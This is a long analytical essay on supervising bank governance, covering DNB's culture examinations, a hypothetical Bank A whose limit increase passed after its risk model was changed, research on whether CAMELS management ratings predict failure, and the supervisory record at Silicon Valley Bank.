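The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has worked on the second column the longest. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* dates the programme to 2010, after the financial crisis convinced the bank that supervising "figures and facts" was no longer enough. DNB pictures a firm's culture as an iceberg with three layers. Behaviour is the visible tip. Below it are group dynamics, meaning how people deal with status, trust and conflict, and at the bottom is the mindset, the beliefs people share but may not state. At Bank A, an examiner might see directors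 approve a proposal without a question (behaviour), learn that the chairman cuts short anyone who doubts the growth plan (group dynamics), and suspect that the board regards caution as disloyalty (mindset).

Each layer down requires more inference. Anyone in the room can confirm that nobody asked a question, but the examiner can only infer the board's attitude to caution. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at DNB, seems to share this worry. In Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*, he is wary of focusing too much on culture and prefers to talk about behaviour, which governance affects.

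By 2015 DNB had carried out about 50 of these examinations across the financial sector, and over the next eight years it examined 19 banks. The Australasian finance institute FINSIA reported, about eight years into the programme, that most of roughly 100 assessments had uncovered behaviour that might create risks. DNB generally examined a bank because it already had a concern, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. The official in charge conceded that the method was no panacea. DNB (2023) concluded that much had improved at banks, though it still wanted directors to spend more time reflecting.

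### One decision at Bank A, examined twice

Suppose Bank A limits its commercial property loans to 200% of its capital. Two years ago these loans reached 190%, and the head of property lending asked to raise the limit to 260%. The board also has a rule that a severe property slump must not cost the bank more than 25% of its capital.

The risk department's model estimated that the bank would lose 12% of its property loans in such a slump. At the old limit of 200% of capital, the loss would be 0.12 × 200% = 24% of capital, just under the board's maximum of 25%. At the proposed limit of 260%, it would be 0.12 × 260% = 31.2%. The highest limit the board's rule would allow was therefore 25%/0.12, or about 208%. Five days later, the department removed the last recession from the model's data. The estimated loss fell to 9% of the loans, or 23.4% of capital at the proposed limit, and the proposal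 passed.

The board saw only the second estimate. The chief risk officer had written to the chief executive suggesting a limit of 205% until someone independent had checked the model, but the suggestion did not reach the directors, who voted unanimously for 260%. Bank A has since lent up to 240% of its capital and has lost nothing.

| Evidence | Paperwork review | Review of judgement |
|---|---|---|
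| Board paper | Complete, and sent a week early | Omitted the first estimate |
| Minutes | Record a discussion and a unanimous vote | Record no question about the size of the loss |
| Risk model | Validation certificate one month out of date | Changed five days after an unwelcome result |
| Objections | None in the minutes | Chief risk officer wanted 205% |
| Pay | Policy up to date | Lending head's bonus rises with the volume of loans |
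| Limit | Never breached | Raised before lending could reach it |
| Finding | Renew the certificate | Directors may have broken their own rule without knowing it |

Both examiners looked at the same decision, and each row of the table is accurate. The first examiner would write to the bank about a certificate. That finding is close to the kind Bowman complains about, and the bank could correct it in an afternoon without learning anything.

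The second examiner's finding is more serious but does not yet prove that the decision was bad. The bank might reply that most of its losses in the last recession came from loans to housebuilders, which it no longer makes. That would be a good reason to change the data. The examiner can test this argument by looking for it in papers written before the first estimate, and by asking the department to rerun the model with only those loans removed. If the estimated loss is near 9%, the change was reasonable, and the remaining fault is that the directors should have seen both estimates. If the bank made the argument only after the examiner asked, and the estimated loss stays near 12%, the bank probably adjusted its model to fit its plans.

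Even then, the examiner can leave the choice of limit to the directors, and need only require them to decide again with both estimates and the chief risk officer's letter in front of them. They might choose 260% again, but they would have to explain why they were relaxing their own rule, and the supervisor would know that they had done it deliberately.

### How the examination turns into box-ticking

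The Toronto Centre distinguishes between the characteristics of governance and its performance. Characteristics include the number of independent directors, the existence of a risk committee and how often it meets. Performance is how the chair runs meetings, how directors challenge managers and how the board satisfies itself that risks are under control. It says many supervisors work through a checklist of characteristics, which they can often do from their desks. Some are reluctant to make judgements at all, or to question eminent directors. The result, as Balan and colleagues describe it, is that a firm can appear formally compliant while lacking effective oversight.

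Examiners understandably prefer findings that are easy to prove. An expired certificate is easy to find, and the bank cannot dispute it. Establishing that the board did not understand its own decision takes weeks of reading, and managers will contest the finding line by line. An examiner who has ten banks to cover and must satisfy her own supervisor will tend to concentrate on problems like expired certificates.

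Firms also adapt to how they are assessed. Once a bank learns that examiners search its minutes for signs of challenge, whoever writes the minutes will make sure to include some. Some of the good practices in the ECB's draft would be hard to fake, such as bonuses that fall when an employee breaches a limit. But the draft also includes posters about compliance in meeting rooms, blogs by directors about risk, and training with a test at the end, all of which a bank could adopt within a month while continuing to raise its limits. Even the ECB's effort to make its guidance less like a rulebook may create paperwork, since PwC Legal advises banks to keep an evidence-based explanation whenever they depart from the guidance.

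A bank can manufacture evidence for any examination, but some kinds are harder to manufacture than others. Emails and drafts that predate the examiner's visit are better evidence than a statement prepared for it. Refused proposals and forfeited bonuses are stronger evidence than policies that would permit them, because the bank had to give something up. If the examiner selects decisions to review without warning, the bank has less time to tidy its records. The Toronto Centre also suggests attending a board meeting, which reveals things that minutes do not, although directors may behave differently with a supervisor in the room.

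### Whether having to explain a decision improves it

Psychologists have tested whether people make better judgements when they must justify how they reached them (process accountability) or when only the result counts (outcome accountability). *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared the two in laboratory experiments. Only process accountability improved people's judgements. A plausible reason is that people who must explain their method need to have one, while people judged only on the result can become anxious about it without learning how to do better.

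*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, sets out when having to explain a judgement improves it. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy and the process of judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to adopt its view instead of thinking the question through. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments to defend what they did.

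If Bank A's directors know that the examiner likes limits of 200%, they may choose 200% and write a paper supporting it, and the examiner will learn nothing about their judgement. If the examiner arrives two years after the vote, the directors will probably defend their decision. An examination can still improve their next decision if they expect it and cannot guess which answer the examiner prefers.

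This is awkward for supervisors, because banks reasonably want to know what supervisors expect of them. Elderson notes that the ECB often issued its guidance at the banks' request. The best compromise is probably to publish the questions but not the answers. A bank can know that examiners will ask which estimates reached the board without knowing what limit the examiners would have chosen.

A larger experiment gives more support to outcome accountability. Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture of the two, or neither. All three accountable groups forecast better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their process,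 and their lead grew over time. However, those accountable for their process shared knowledge in a way that helped others forecast well. The mixed group was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

This is good evidence that judging people by their process is not always better. A supervisor who could score a bank's directors on hundreds of predictions should do so. But the forecasters had a steady supply of questions whose answers were known within months, and Bank A's directors have not had that. A board finds out whether its property limit was too high perhaps once a decade.

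Parts of a bank's work resemble the tournament. Managers predict loan growth, late payments, staff losses and the cost of projects, and most of these predictions prove right or wrong within a year. An examiner could collect the forecasts from old board papers and see how far out they were, in which direction, and whether anyone at the bank had compared them with the results. If the forecasts have been too optimistic for eight years in a row and the directors still accept them, the directors have a poor method, even if the bank is profitable.

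### When examiners disagree

Opponents of this kind of supervision call it subjective, and there is strong evidence that a bank's grade depends on who gives it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares the grades that state and federal examiners gave to the same state-chartered American banks at successive examinations. The examiners took turns on a fixed schedule, so neither the banks nor the agencies chose who would carry out each examination. Comparing grades for the same bank matters because different agencies usually supervise different banks, and one agency's banks may really be worse.

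Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly offset this by upgrading banks more often. The researchers attributed the gap to how much weight each group gave local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in resources. They found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

These ratings cover capital and earnings as well as management. If examiners disagree about a grade that rests partly on accounts, they probably disagree at least as much about the quality of a board. An agency can adjust for a group of examiners it knows to be consistently harsher, but it is much harder to correct for an examiner who is harsh with one bank and lenient with the next for no identifiable reason.

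The simplest way to limit the problem is to make examiners state their evidence. A bank cannot test or answer a finding that "the board is passive", so the examiner should write something the bank could show to be wrong, such as "the directors approved a limit of 260% without seeing an estimate that broke their own rule". The examiner should also write down what evidence would change the finding, as in the case of the housebuilders. Balan and her co-authors found that many agencies define their rating levels too broadly to ensure consistency, so definitions help less than one might hope.

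Agencies can then compare examiners with one another. The Toronto Centre recommends panels of supervisors who test a colleague's judgement and check that similar firms receive similar treatment. In its hypothetical example, an examiner finds serious weaknesses in a firm's governance and proposes improvements, and a panel reviews the evidence before agreeing that the improvements are necessary and proportionate. Balan and colleagues report that all eight jurisdictions they studied have some form of quality control over ratings. British supervisors spend half a day discussing the risks of each major bank, and a committee chaired by the governor of the Bank of England validates the findings. The supervisors can also commission an independent expert to report on a bank at the bank's expense, and they choose the expert themselves when they have little confidence in the bank's managers.

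A panel reads only what the examiner wrote, so it can spot a conclusion that the evidence does not support but will seldom notice evidence the examiner missed. It may also encourage examiners to conform, through the mechanism Lerner and Tetlock describe. An examiner who knows that the panel dislikes harsh grades for profitable banks has a reason not to propose one. Asking panel members to grade the file separately, before they discuss it or see the examiner's grade, would reduce this pressure and show the agency how much its own people disagree.

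A bank can appeal against a grade it thinks is unfair, which gives examiners a reason to write findings that would survive an appeal. But a bank won't appeal when an examiner rates its weak board too generously, so an agency that relied on appeals to correct its mistakes would gradually become more lenient. To balance this, the agency would also need to review some favourable grades, preferably chosen at random.

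All of these remedies can bring examiners' grades closer together, which is fairer to the banks but does not make the grades accurate. If every examiner in an agency mistakes a chief executive's confidence for competence, they will agree on the wrong grade.

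## Whether governance ratings predict later trouble

To test whether examiners' governance grades predict later trouble at banks like Bank A, a researcher has to compare banks whose accounts look equally good and check whether those with poor grades get into trouble more often. Badly governed banks often have bad accounts too, and supervisors can see from the accounts alone that a bank is losing money. Governance grades are worth assigning only if they help predict trouble beyond what the accounts already show.

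### What regulators disagree about

Balan and colleagues regard governance assessments as leading indicators, which worsen before a bank's financial figures do. In the United States, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rejected a similar claim in August 2026, when they adopted a rule that directs examiners towards material financial risk. Some commenters on the draft had argued that a bank's policies and procedures could give early warning of financial trouble. The agencies replied in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) that the commenters had not demonstrated this link, and that the claim did not match the agencies' supervisory experience.

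The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Balan and colleagues write about how well a board oversees and decides, while the agencies were answering a claim about policies and procedures, which are closer to paperwork. A regulator could consistently believe that the quality of directors' judgement predicts failure but the quality of written procedures does not. Most of the evidence concerns the management rating, which combines the two, so it cannot fully settle either claim.

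The agencies can reasonably ask for evidence before they let examiners act on a warning sign. But outsiders cannot check the agencies' supervisory experience any more easily than they can check the commenters' assertion, and the OCC itself had published evidence on the management rating five years earlier.

### What the ratings have predicted

In an OCC working paper, Gaul and Jones (2021) studied CAMELS ratings from 1984 to 2020 and found that the composite rating and the management rating were each significant predictors of banks' later performance and risk. The period is useful because it includes the many American bank failures of the 1980s, the 2008 crisis and some long quiet stretches. "Significant" here means that chance is unlikely to explain the relationship, which could still be weak because researchers with decades of ratings can detect even a weak one.

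Wheelock and Wilson (2005), in *The Contribution of On-Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model*, looked at failure itself. They used a hazard model, which estimates a bank's chance of failing in the next short period, given that it has survived so far. The usual form is:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *b*₂*x*₂(*t*) + …)

Here *h*₀ is a baseline hazard that all banks share. Each *x* is a fact about the bank at time *t*, such as its capital or its latest rating, and each *b* measures how much that fact matters. If the rating's *b* were 0.7, a one-step worsening would roughly double the hazard, because exp(0.7) is about 2. If it were zero, the rating would add no predictive information beyond the other facts in the model.

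Wheelock and Wilson found that examiners' composite and component ratings both help explain the hazard of failure. They also found that a downgrade raises the probability of failure more at a bank whose rating is already weak. For Bank A, which appears healthy, a fall from 2 to 3 would therefore change the estimated chance of failure less than a fall from 3 to 4 would at a bank already in difficulty. The ratings seem to be most informative about banks that a supervisor would be watching anyway.

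The evidence is also rather old. Wheelock and Wilson circulated the analysis as a working paper in 1999, so it includes no failures after that year. King, Nuxoll and Yeager (2005), in *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?*, found that the characteristics of failing banks had changed over the previous ten years, and warned that supervisors' statistical models might no longer fit the industry. Gaul and Jones use much later data, which reduces this concern for the management rating.

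In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which American agencies agree common standards, proposed to tie CAMELS ratings more closely to material financial risk. In the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the agencies nonetheless acknowledged research by Correia and colleagues (2025) suggesting that the existing ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheets alone. They accepted that new definitions might make the ratings less informative, but thought this unlikely.

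None of this proves that examiners can judge a board, because they also read loan files, which the public never sees. The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions*, a review of research from the 1990s, reports a general consensus that the private information in the ratings is useful to supervisors, and gives details of problem loans as an example. A rating could therefore predict failure better than the published accounts because an examiner had found bad loans, even if the examiner understood nothing about the directors. To isolate governance, a researcher would need to compare banks with the same accounts and the same confidential loan grades but different management grades.

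Deciding what counts as a correct prediction raises a similar difficulty. *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking* (2022) presents evidence that subjective assessments of managers produce useful "soft" information, which is hard to express in figures. Part of that evidence is that the assessments match examiners' later decisions. But an examiner who reads a previous examiner's poor opinion of a chief executive may act on it without having learned anything new. Losses and failures are better tests because examiners do not decide them.

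### Governance measured from public data

Researchers can measure governance themselves instead of relying on examiners. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at US bank holding companies. The index used facts such as whether a company had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. During the 2008 crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans, better returns and less exposure to rare, very large losses.

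This result is the closest of these to Bank A's situation, because the scores date from good years and the outcomes from a bad one. It does not prove that strong risk officers made the companies safer, since cautious owners might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. In that case, ordering every bank to pay its risk officer more might not make banks safer, but a supervisor could still use the index to decide which banks to examine.

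Evidence from American banks between 2010 and 2018 is more mixed. Researchers paired each failed bank with a surviving bank of similar size, then tried to tell them apart using financial ratios, governance data or both. Adding governance data made predictions more accurate and extended them to three years before failure. The useful governance variables were the chief executive's share of top managers' pay, unequal voting rights among shareholders, and institutional ownership. In an initial test one year before failure, none of the board measures distinguished failed banks from survivors.

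The researchers counted banks as failed if they had merged or left the stock exchange, though some banks merge or delist for reasons other than distress. Pairing failed banks with surviving ones also makes prediction look easier than it is. When half the banks in a sample fail, a random guess that a bank will fail is right about half the time, but the same guess would almost always be wrong in the real population, where hardly any banks fail.

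### Where other evidence does better

Ratings go out of date. Cole and Gunther, in *A CAMEL rating's shelf life*, compared bank examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used only public accounting data. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than two quarters, the model usually predicted more accurately than the rating whether the bank would survive. By this measure, a rating updated once a year is less accurate than the model for about half the year.

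That result counts against the view that governance grades predict trouble years in advance. A grade that reflects a lasting weakness in how a bank makes decisions should stay informative longer than a measure of its capital on one date. But the result may not apply to governance grades, because the decay concerns the overall rating, much of which does describe the bank's condition on one date. Comparing how well old management ratings and old capital ratings predict later trouble would be more useful than arguing about the overall rating.

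Share prices may also reflect trouble before examiners find it. Curry, Elmer and Fissel found in *Regulator Use of Market Data* that share returns and related measures tended to fall, or otherwise move, long before formal downgrades. Markets cannot replace examiners at banks whose shares do not trade, and the same steady profits that mislead everyone else may mislead investors. Still, a rating that changes after the share price does is hard to call a leading indicator. CAMELS ratings also tend to improve in economic upturns and worsen in downturns, so they are most favourable in good times, when an early warning would be most valuable.

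In the May 2026 proposal, the agencies cited their own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025. They found that composite and component ratings generally move together, though how closely varies over time, and that management had the most influence on the composite, particularly in recent years. These findings may look like further evidence against the management rating. Banks had complained that it carried too much weight, and the agencies proposed to stop giving it special consideration.

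But the analysis covered how examiners arrive at a composite rating, not whether the management rating predicts failure. The management rating should have more influence than the other components if it predicts failure better than they do, and none if it predicts nothing. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argued that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The FFIEC (2026) nevertheless announced final revisions on 4 December and recommended that its members adopt them.

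### Why the grades are hard to test

Examiners see a bank's figures before they grade its managers. A former regional lawyer for the FDIC wrote in Banking Exchange's *Let's Take CAMELS Out for a Test Drive* that the other CAMELS components have historically driven the management rating at community banks. He wrote that even the best managers in the world would get a 4 or 5 if their bank had many bad loans, low earnings and little capital. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, made a related complaint in an OCC statement on the May proposal, which he thought did too little about "double counting" within the management rating.

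If the lawyer is right, management ratings will correlate with failure even when examiners know nothing about management, because bad loans both lower the ratings and cause failures. Researchers can correct for this by including bad loans in their models. At Bank A, the bias would instead raise the passive board's rating, because the bank has been profitable for eight years.

The agencies also asked commenters whether management should rarely get a less than satisfactory grade when every other component is satisfactory. A strict rule of this kind would remove most double counting at healthy banks, but also most of the management rating's value there, because a grade that always agreed with the others would add no information to them (Holmström's informativeness principle).

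A poor grade can also prevent the failure it predicted, by prompting the bank to correct its faults. The more often this happens, the less accurate the grades look. Suppose that 10 out of 100 weakly governed banks would fail if supervisors left them alone, compared with 2 out of 100 strongly governed ones. Examiners give all the weak banks a poor grade, and six of the ten heading for failure correct their faults in time. A researcher would later find four failures among the weak banks and two among the strong ones. Poorly graded banks would appear twice as likely to fail, when they would have been five times as likely without intervention.

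Studies can also overstate how well ratings predict trouble, because a downgrade can itself weaken a bank. In the Federal Register, the agencies cited research in which downgraded banks had substantially lower loan growth than others. Gaul and Jones found that when more banks hold high-risk ratings, lending falls and unemployment rises in the following quarters. A bank that loses borrowers after a downgrade may report weaker earnings, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the rating predicted trouble.

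Failures are also rare and come in clusters. A hundred banks that fail in the same property slump provide far fewer than a hundred separate tests of examiners' judgement. Gaul and Jones partly avoided this problem by studying performance and risk, which vary every year at every bank. But they tested something slightly different, since a bank can have a disappointing year without being in any danger.

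Outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests because the ratings are confidential, so much of the research comes from the agencies or from people to whom they give access. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) notes that banks generally cannot challenge their ratings in public either. *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (Jauquet, Denson and colleagues, 2026) reports that some comments on the May proposal suggested publishing composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. That might frighten depositors at a bank still fixing its problems. Publishing the ratings after ten years, including those for management, would carry much less risk and would let independent researchers settle some of these arguments.

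### Why most banks with poor grades survive

On average, banks with poor management ratings probably do worse later. The evidence is fairly good for the ratings as a whole, at least while they are recent, and weaker for examiners' judgement of governance on its own. But a supervisor can infer little about any one bank from a difference between averages.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 banks, 20 fail within two years. Examiners had given poor management grades to 13 of those 20 and to 15% of the banks that survived. The 13-in-20 rate is close to the record of composite ratings in the FDIC study that the OCC cites.

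| Management grade | Failed | Survived | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 13 | 147 | 160 | 8.1% |
| Satisfactory or better | 7 | 833 | 840 | 0.8% |
| All banks | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

A bank with a poor grade is nearly ten times as likely to fail as a bank with a better one. This is useful to an agency with too few examiners, which could cover 65% of the failures by watching 16% of the banks closely. Yet 147 of the 160 banks with poor grades survive, and each of them can truthfully say that the examiners' fears did not come true. In a quieter period, when only 2 banks in 1,000 failed, less than 1% of the banks with poor grades would fail, even with grading of the same quality.

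Critics of American supervision reasonably point out that about 47% of large institutions counted as "not well managed" under the Federal Reserve rules in force until January 2026, and that few of them failed. One deficient grade, whether for capital, liquidity, or governance and controls, was enough for the label. By the same arithmetic, the few failures do not by themselves show that the examiners were wrong about nearly all of these institutions.

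Most of the labelled institutions would have survived even if the label had been an excellent predictor of failure, so their survival does not show that it was a poor one. Suppose that 2% of all large institutions were going to fail, and that all of these had the label. Since 47% of large institutions had the label, only 0.02/0.47, or about 4.3%, of the labelled ones would fail. To find out whether the label predicted failure, one would have to compare the failure rate among the 47% with the rate among the other 53%. That comparison would prove little, because there are only a few dozen large institutions and hardly any have failed.

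The 47% is better evidence that the label is too broad to help supervisors much in deciding where to look hardest. A label that covers nearly half of all institutions can multiply the estimated risk of failure at any one of them by at most 1/0.47, or about 2.1, however skilled the examiners are. A grade that covered the worst 5% could in principle multiply the estimate by 20, though it would also miss more of the banks that later failed.

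### What a poor grade would mean for Bank A

A bank's survival does not even prove that an examiner was wrong about its governance. Under the earlier assumption, a weakly governed bank has a 5% chance of failing each year and a strongly governed one has a 0.5% chance. In this example, a good examiner is four times as likely to give a poor grade to a weakly governed bank as to a strongly governed one. If that examiner gives Bank A a poor grade, a second examiner who is just as good and works independently might agree.

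| Evidence about Bank A | Probability that it is weakly governed | Probability that it fails within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-year record only | 41% | 4.6% |
| Record and one poor grade | 73% | 7.4% |
| Record and two independent poor grades | 92% | 9.0% |
| Certain knowledge that it is weak | 100% | 9.8% |

The grades make a large difference to what the supervisor should believe about the board, and a modest one to the chance that the bank will fail soon. Even a supervisor who knew for certain that Bank A was weakly governed should expect it to be open in two years. The right-hand column therefore doesn't support dismissing the bank's managers on the grounds that failure is imminent. A supervisor can justify asking the board to explain its last few increases in limits using the middle column alone.

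The second grade counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If both examiners relied on the chief risk officer's letter about the property limit, their agreement adds little. It would be more useful for the second examiner to look at a different decision. On these figures, a weakly governed bank has about a 90% chance of still being profitable two years later, so Bank A's profit at that point would be weak evidence that both examiners were mistaken, though its directors will probably say they were.

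## What happened at organisations that looked sound on their figures

Supervisors have dealt with real organisations that resembled the invented Bank A. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, while Commonwealth Bank of Australia never came close to failing. BP's Texas City refinery is an example from outside banking. All four had some figures that looked good while their managers handled an important risk badly. The evidence is fullest for SVB because the Federal Reserve published grades and letters that normally stay secret.

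### Silicon Valley Bank's grades

SVB took deposits from young technology companies and the venture capital funds that financed them. When these companies could raise money easily, deposits grew quickly, and SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds that were very unlikely to default. Its assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion within a few years. In every examination from 2017 to 2021, examiners gave SVB the best possible grade for liquidity and a 2, meaning satisfactory, for everything else. The Federal Reserve (2021) told the bank in May that its earnings were satisfactory, its liquidity was strong, and it was adequately controlling its exposure to market risk.

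Examiners also knew a good deal about the bank's governance. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own work seven weeks after the failure. One chapter, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, sets out what examiners told the bank at each rating.

| Date of ratings letter | What examiners thought of governance | Management rating |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Risk management still well short of official guidance | 2 |
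| April 2020 | Risk department immature, without enough authority, tools or staff | 2 |
| May 2021 | Managers reacted to problems instead of finding them | 2 |
| August 2022 | Board, risk management and internal audit all ineffective | 3 |

The reviewers thought the faults described in May 2021 could already have justified a rating of 3. Examiners had kept it at 2 because the bank was performing well and its weaknesses had not yet caused losses. Supervisors had apparently favoured profitable firms in this way before. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, highlights a passage in which the reviewers cited earlier findings that supervisors defer to firms more when profits are good.

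SVB passed $100 billion in assets in early 2021, and a larger and more experienced supervisory team took over that summer. The team's first major examination, which covered liquidity, produced six findings in November. Two were matters requiring immediate attention, the more urgent kind of MRA. The team considered grading the bank's governance "Deficient-1", the second-lowest of the four LFI grades. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only six months earlier, and officials decided they needed more evidence to overturn that grade. They postponed the rating and examined governance in early 2022. In May they issued three urgent findings, on the board, the risk programme and internal audit, and in August they issued the downgrade.

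A Deficient-1 grade normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to correct its faults. Officials began drafting one soon after the downgrade and, according to the Federal Reserve, were still drafting it when the bank failed almost seven months later.

By then, rising interest rates had cut the value of SVB's bonds, and its customers were drawing down their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion after-tax loss on bond sales and said it needed new capital. Over the next 24 hours, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, according to Senate testimony by California's bank regulator (Hewlett 2023). The authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

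### How SVB changed its measurements

SVB measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One was an estimate of how a change in rates would affect interest income over the following year. The other was the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. When interest rates change by Δ*r*, EVE changes by roughly

ΔEVE ≈ −(*D*ₐ × *A* − *D*ₗ × *L*) × Δ*r*

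where *A* is assets, *L* is liabilities, and each *D* is a duration, roughly the average number of years before the money comes in or goes out. A bank knows fairly well when its bonds will pay. It has to guess how long its depositors will stay, since most of them can leave at any time.

The guess about how long deposits stay greatly affects a bank's estimated loss when rates rise. An invented bank has assets of $100, deposits of $92 and equity of $8, and its assets have a duration of four years. If it assumes that deposits stay for two years on average, its estimated loss from a rise of one percentage point in rates is (4 × 100 − 2 × 92) × 0.01 = $2.16, or 27% of its equity. If it assumes three and a half years, the estimate falls to $0.78, or about 10%, even though its assets and deposits are the same.

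SVB's managers made this kind of change in April 2022. The EVE measure had been outside the bank's own limits for most of the time since September 2020. They could have brought it back within the limits by selling long-term bonds or buying protection against rising rates. Instead, they assumed that depositors would stay longer. The 2023 reviewers found little support for this assumption. Managers were also removing hedges that protected the bank's income if rates rose, because they worried more about a fall in rates. At the end of August 2022, the bank's liquidity stress test showed it about $18 billion short of the cash it might need within 30 days. In October, managers also changed two of that test's assumptions, which lowered the requirement by about $13 billion.

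Unlike Bank A, which raises a limit whenever its business reaches it, SVB kept its limits and changed how it measured its risk. The full board may not have known about the breaches. Its statement of how much risk the bank would accept did not include EVE, and although the board's risk committee heard about the breaches, the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. Investors could not see the breaches either. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, read the 2021 and 2022 disclosures of the three banks that failed that spring. All three said they had set thresholds for interest-rate or liquidity risk, but none disclosed when it had crossed them.

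Examiners noted the breaches in three successive annual examinations but never required the bank to correct them. In January 2022, managers told supervisors that they might start assuming deposits would stay at the bank longer, and the supervisors recorded no concern.

### Whether supervisors were slow or distracted

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, oversaw the 2023 review. He blamed the bank's board and managers first. He also concluded that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it correct known faults, including weak governance. He added that they had worked under rules and policies that the Federal Reserve had loosened since 2018.

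Critics think the supervisors were looking at the wrong things. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), one witness argued that bank supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" and had lost sight of the core financial risks. According to Starling Insights, Bowman similarly thinks the old approach led both examiners and the bank to overlook or play down interest-rate and liquidity risk.

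A list of what examiners were asking SVB to correct is a fair test of this criticism. The Federal Reserve listed 31 findings that were still open when the bank closed, about three times the number at similar banks, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data security and outside suppliers | 15 |
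| Liquidity | 6 |
| Board, risk programme and internal audit | 3 |
| Lending and capital planning | 3 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 |
| Interest-rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Nearly half of the findings concerned technology, data and suppliers, which had nothing to do with the bank's failure. Only one concerned interest-rate risk, and examiners did not issue it until November 2022. The Federal Reserve's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive, explained that by then the bank's model was predicting that its income would rise while its actual income was falling. The technology, data and supplier findings were not necessarily trivial, since a bank needs good security to protect customer data. But managers had to answer all 31 findings, and having so many made it harder to tell which ones mattered most.

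Bowman went further in a speech in October 2026, saying that none of the 54 findings issued since 2019 had addressed the bank's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Taken literally, her claim is hard to reconcile with the list of findings. In November 2021, for example, examiners told SVB that it had not properly tested its sources of emergency funding, and in March 2023 it could not raise emergency funds quickly enough.

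A narrower version of her claim is correct. The liquidity findings concerned the bank's practices, such as how it designed its stress tests and set its limits. Examiners did not tell SVB that its deposits were too likely to run or that it held too little readily available cash. In August 2022, nine months after finding that the stress tests were unreliable, they still described the bank's liquidity as sufficient.

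The best evidence of distraction is that the new team discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk in 2022 but postponed it until the third quarter of 2023 so that it could examine governance and liquidity first. The bank failed before the examination took place. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB’s Interest Rate Risk* reported that the Federal Reserve's inspector general also criticised supervisors for not reviewing this risk despite warnings about rising rates.

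However, an interest in governance only partly explains the postponement. Examiners had rated the bank's sensitivity to market risk satisfactory for years, and supervisors spend most of their time on areas with poor grades or open findings. So a good grade led to less scrutiny, which made the grade less likely to change. Before 2021, one examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and models as well, in two or three weeks. The hours supervisors spent on SVB fell between 2017 and 2019, while the bank was growing rapidly. Cutting governance work would have freed some time, but the Federal Reserve was giving the bank too little attention overall.

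A faster downgrade probably would not have saved the bank either. The draft memorandum dealt with governance and liquidity, so SVB might have signed it, hired a new chief risk officer and reorganised internal audit while keeping the bonds. By August 2022 interest rates had already risen sharply, and selling the bonds would have meant taking large losses. Acting in November 2021 would have been more useful, because the bank still had its hedges and could have reduced its risk much more cheaply, but someone would still have had to ask about the bonds.

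On this record, slowness explains the supervisory failure better than distraction, because examiners had seen both the weak governance and the breached limits. They mistakenly treated governance and interest-rate risk as separate subjects and examined them in turn. If the governance examination in early 2022 had reviewed a handful of decisions, the plan to lengthen the deposit assumptions would have been an obvious one to include. Asking who had approved it, and on what evidence, would have led examiners directly to the bonds. Examiners instead found that the risk programme was ineffective, which was true but did not identify where the bank was about to lose money.

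### The second review

In 2026 the Federal Reserve hired Starling, the consulting firm that publishes Starling Insights, to re-examine the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Federal Reserve staff did the earlier review quickly and within a limited scope. Bowman announced Starling's first findings in September, but the Federal Reserve had not then released the full report.

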